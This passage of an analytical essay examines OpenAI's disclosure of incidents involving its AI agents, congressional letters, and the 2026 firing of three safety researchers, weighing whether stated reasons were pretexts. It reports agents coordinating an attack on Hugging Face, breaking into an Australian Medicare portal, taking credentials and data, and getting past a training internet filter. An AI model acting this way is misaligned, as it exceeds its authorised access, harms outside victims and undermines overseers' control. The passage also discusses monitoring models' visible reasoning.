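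OpenAI then disclosed far more than it ever has about the 2023 breach. It let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records and publish a report. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated and some 700 had joined the attack. Casar said this was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. He also complained that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not examine anything after 13 July. Even so, OpenAI would probably not have invited them in if it had been determined to hide the scale of the incident, though it had less to lose by then because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

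The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to defend. An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI waited at least ten days after learning of this before it told the government, and nearly six weeks if it found out at the beginning of August. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the company took "way too long to inform the Government". On 6 October OpenAI admitted that its response had not been good enough.

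Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI had spent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying the organisations they had affected, so it may have had a backlog. It could still have sent a short warning while it worked out the details. OpenAI's silence in 2023 left no known victim outside the company exposed, but in this case the victim heard nothing. However, OpenAI did eventually tell the authorities this time.

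OpenAI moved faster in late September. An agent got past an internet filter during training on 20 September, and by 25 September the company had reported this and said it was pausing other training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. No customer data seems to have been involved, and outsiders might never have noticed, so neither rule that could explain OpenAI's conduct in 2023 predicts this disclosure. But by then members of Congress were demanding answers about the company's agents, and another concealed incident would have been very damaging if it had come out.

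In these cases, OpenAI was sometimes slow to disclose but not consistently silent. They are an imperfect guide to 2023, when OpenAI was the victim of a breach, because a company has a much stronger duty to disclose that its software broke into a government's computers than to disclose that it was hacked itself.

### What members of Congress say OpenAI has withheld

Greg Casar and 28 other members of the House sent Altman 23 questions on 10 August (Greg Casar's office, 2026). Among other things, they asked for OpenAI's internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to affected parties, police, other developers or governments. Dated copies of those rules could help explain the 2023 decision by showing whether the executives followed a policy or improvised.

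OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. In his September letter, Casar called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open. He still did not know whether OpenAI had shared information about the attack with law enforcement or any government agency, and wrote, "Your response names none." The company also had not said how often in the past year its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits, how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone, or what happened to the credentials and data the models took.

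OpenAI did not answer the question about law enforcement, which is reminiscent of its executives' decision not to call the FBI in 2023. But it may have told an agency and preferred not to discuss it with Casar. The authorities could also learn of the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI because the victim had announced it, whereas in 2023 they would have depended on OpenAI to tell them about the breach.

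A third letter, dated 29 October and signed by 20 House Democrats, contains a more damaging complaint. The August letter had asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company of the risk of such an incident. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring new models did so months before the attack. OpenAI's reply did not mention those warnings, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If the people who drafted the reply knew about the warnings, they withheld unwelcome information from members of Congress who had asked for it. They may not have known, or may not have thought that a complaint about monitoring counted as a warning of this kind of attack.

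Greg Casar is a critic who wants federal limits on AI companies, and his requests are letters rather than subpoenas. His office says he told OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that its unwillingness to provide information was "deeply concerning", the same words he used to OpenAI. Reluctance to answer Congress may therefore reflect how AI companies and their lawyers behave in general more than anything particular to OpenAI.

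### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, on the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. People can read that reasoning to catch a model misbehaving. The researchers wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that do more of their thinking where people can't read it.

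On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, some of which were set to delete themselves.

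About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates this to 1 October. By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- **Korbak** heard that it was because of the way he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.
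- **Balesni** heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal for an agreement between companies with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- **Wang** heard that it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

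All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any of it to The Information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their work on an agreement between companies. They also ask OpenAI's oversight bodies to keep a promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

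OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said the investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was, according to the full statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

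### Were the stated reasons a pretext?

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more outside pressure on AI companies, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI's reasons were probably pretexts. He says they were weak and differed for each person, even though OpenAI fired all three at once. But an employer who finds several people at fault in one investigation may well dismiss them at the same time so that they cannot warn one another or delete files. Different people may also have broken different rules.

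OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and someone worried about hackers could reasonably use them. An investigator looking for a leak would still find them suspicious. The missing messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's case.

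Wang's dismissal is harder to explain. In its first statement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. Its spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. If so, the reason Wang says she heard was either wrong or incomplete. OpenAI may have objected to what it thought she did with the email's contents, although she says she shared them with nobody. The researchers also mention a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. It is not publicly known whether that memo was the email Wang opened.

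OpenAI's best explanation for its vagueness is that it keeps personnel matters private, but this doesn't explain keeping the reasons from the researchers themselves. Korbak says nobody told him what he had said or done, or when. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". The company could be protecting a witness, preparing for a lawsuit, or staying vague because its case is weak.

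Balesni himself has suggested a less sinister explanation, writing on X that part of him wished the firing was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. In that case, the firing would be unfair but not an act of suppression.

### How similar was Aschenbrenner's case?

| | Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 |
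|---|---|---|
| Alleged sharing | The preparedness document, which he admits sending to three outside researchers | Information about model designs, allegedly to Greenblatt; all three deny sharing anything confidential |
| Defence | Such sharing was normal, and he removed sensitive details | Korbak and Balesni say outside contact was part of their work, and Balesni says he removed sensitive details; Wang says she shared nothing |
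| Contact with the board | He sent the security memo to board members | Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive |
| What OpenAI told them | He had leaked, and the security memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him | A different reason for each, with no mention of an earlier warning |
| What it put in writing | No written reasons are public | Nothing that explained what they had mishandled, they say |
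| What it said publicly | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" | They broke rules on sensitive information, and OpenAI did not fire them for raising concerns |

All of the entries about what OpenAI told people in private come from the people it fired.

The biggest similarity is that OpenAI punished safety researchers for contact with outsiders that the researchers considered part of their normal work. Wang's case fits less well, because the reason she says she was given had nothing to do with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner and Balesni had also each taken a concern to directors before losing their jobs. But Balesni says he understood that senior people supported his work, and there is no report that anyone disciplined him for talking to a director.

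OpenAI had a better reason to investigate in 2026 than in Aschenbrenner's case. Details of a new model's design are algorithmic secrets that could help a competitor, whereas the line OpenAI objected to in his document was about planning dates. But the evidence that the three shared such secrets is weaker, because Aschenbrenner admits sending the document.

The 2026 accounts contain nothing like OpenAI's alleged remark about the security memo, which is the main evidence linking Aschenbrenner's firing to his complaint. Thezvi points out that OpenAI made itself look worse by giving Aschenbrenner such an explicit reason, and suggests that this may have affected how it handled the new firings. If so, the 2026 accounts may be vague only because OpenAI's lawyers had learned to say less.

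### What happened after the firings

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other outside assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Their wider fear was partly right. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but under the November agreements the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three researchers think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. Balesni says that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he was fired, and that nobody could explain to him why they had to after that promise.

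Apollo's terms are a useful attempt to protect confidential information without letting OpenAI suppress findings, and they give Apollo more freedom than any outsider had to write about the 2023 breach. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing it. OpenAI can still keep some bad news out of a report this way, though Apollo may say that the company declined to confirm something.

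In their October letter, the House Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A complete answer to the second question should cover Aschenbrenner's dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

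### How much can a pattern prove?

Critics almost immediately connected the firings with earlier ones. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported campaigners' alarm on 1 October. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first whom OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". Girish Sastry, a former employee quoted by thezvi, adapted an old saying: "Once is happenstance, twice is coincidence, a zillion times is… OpenAI." The argument is that one dubious leak charge might be a mistake, but a company that keeps making such charges against safety researchers is probably using them to get rid of critics.

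The same record could come from a company that is simply strict about leaks. If OpenAI fires anyone who gives sensitive information to outsiders, safety researchers will be among the first fired, because they talk to outside safety organisations more than most engineers do. Their constant outside contact also makes leaking a convenient charge for a manager who wants to fire a safety researcher, since a search will usually find something. Both explanations predict repeated leak charges against safety staff, and here too only OpenAI's records of other leak cases could distinguish between them.

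The cases may also be largely unrelated. About thirty months separate the two rounds of firings, and different managers may have made the decisions under different rules. Critics sometimes add cases that are less similar. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) cites a safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users. According to press reports, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denied doing. Her firing might have been retaliation too, but it does not support the claim that OpenAI misuses its confidentiality rules.

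Critics also tend to overlook the outspoken researchers who were not fired. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and nothing suggests that the company dismissed most of them. Balesni wrote publicly, while still employed there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated a lot of public criticism. This does not rule out retaliation against employees who pressed directors for a change or helped outsiders investigate the company, since doing either is riskier than signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues.

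A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the later firings should change someone's view of Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaking charge against him was a pretext, and that firings like those of 2026 are twice as likely at a company that uses such pretexts as at one that is only strict and secretive. If OpenAI's habits stayed the same throughout, her estimate should rise to about 67%. If she thinks it equally likely that the habits stayed the same and that the 2026 firings reveal nothing about the managers of 2024, it should rise only to about 58%. Someone who finds the 2026 reasons much more suspicious would use a ratio higher than two to one, which would raise both results.

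Even that may overstate the evidence, because the cases are not fully independent. The 2026 researchers could have known Aschenbrenner's story when they interpreted their own dismissals, and so could the journalists and bloggers who wrote about them. If his account of his 2024 dismissal is wrong, it may have made the later firings look more suspicious than they were.

The later disclosures have similar limits as evidence about the 2023 breach. The Medicare delay makes it more plausible that OpenAI was slow to tell a government something embarrassing, though the quick report that September suggests it isn't always slow to do so. Neither can show what its executives knew or wanted in the spring of 2023.
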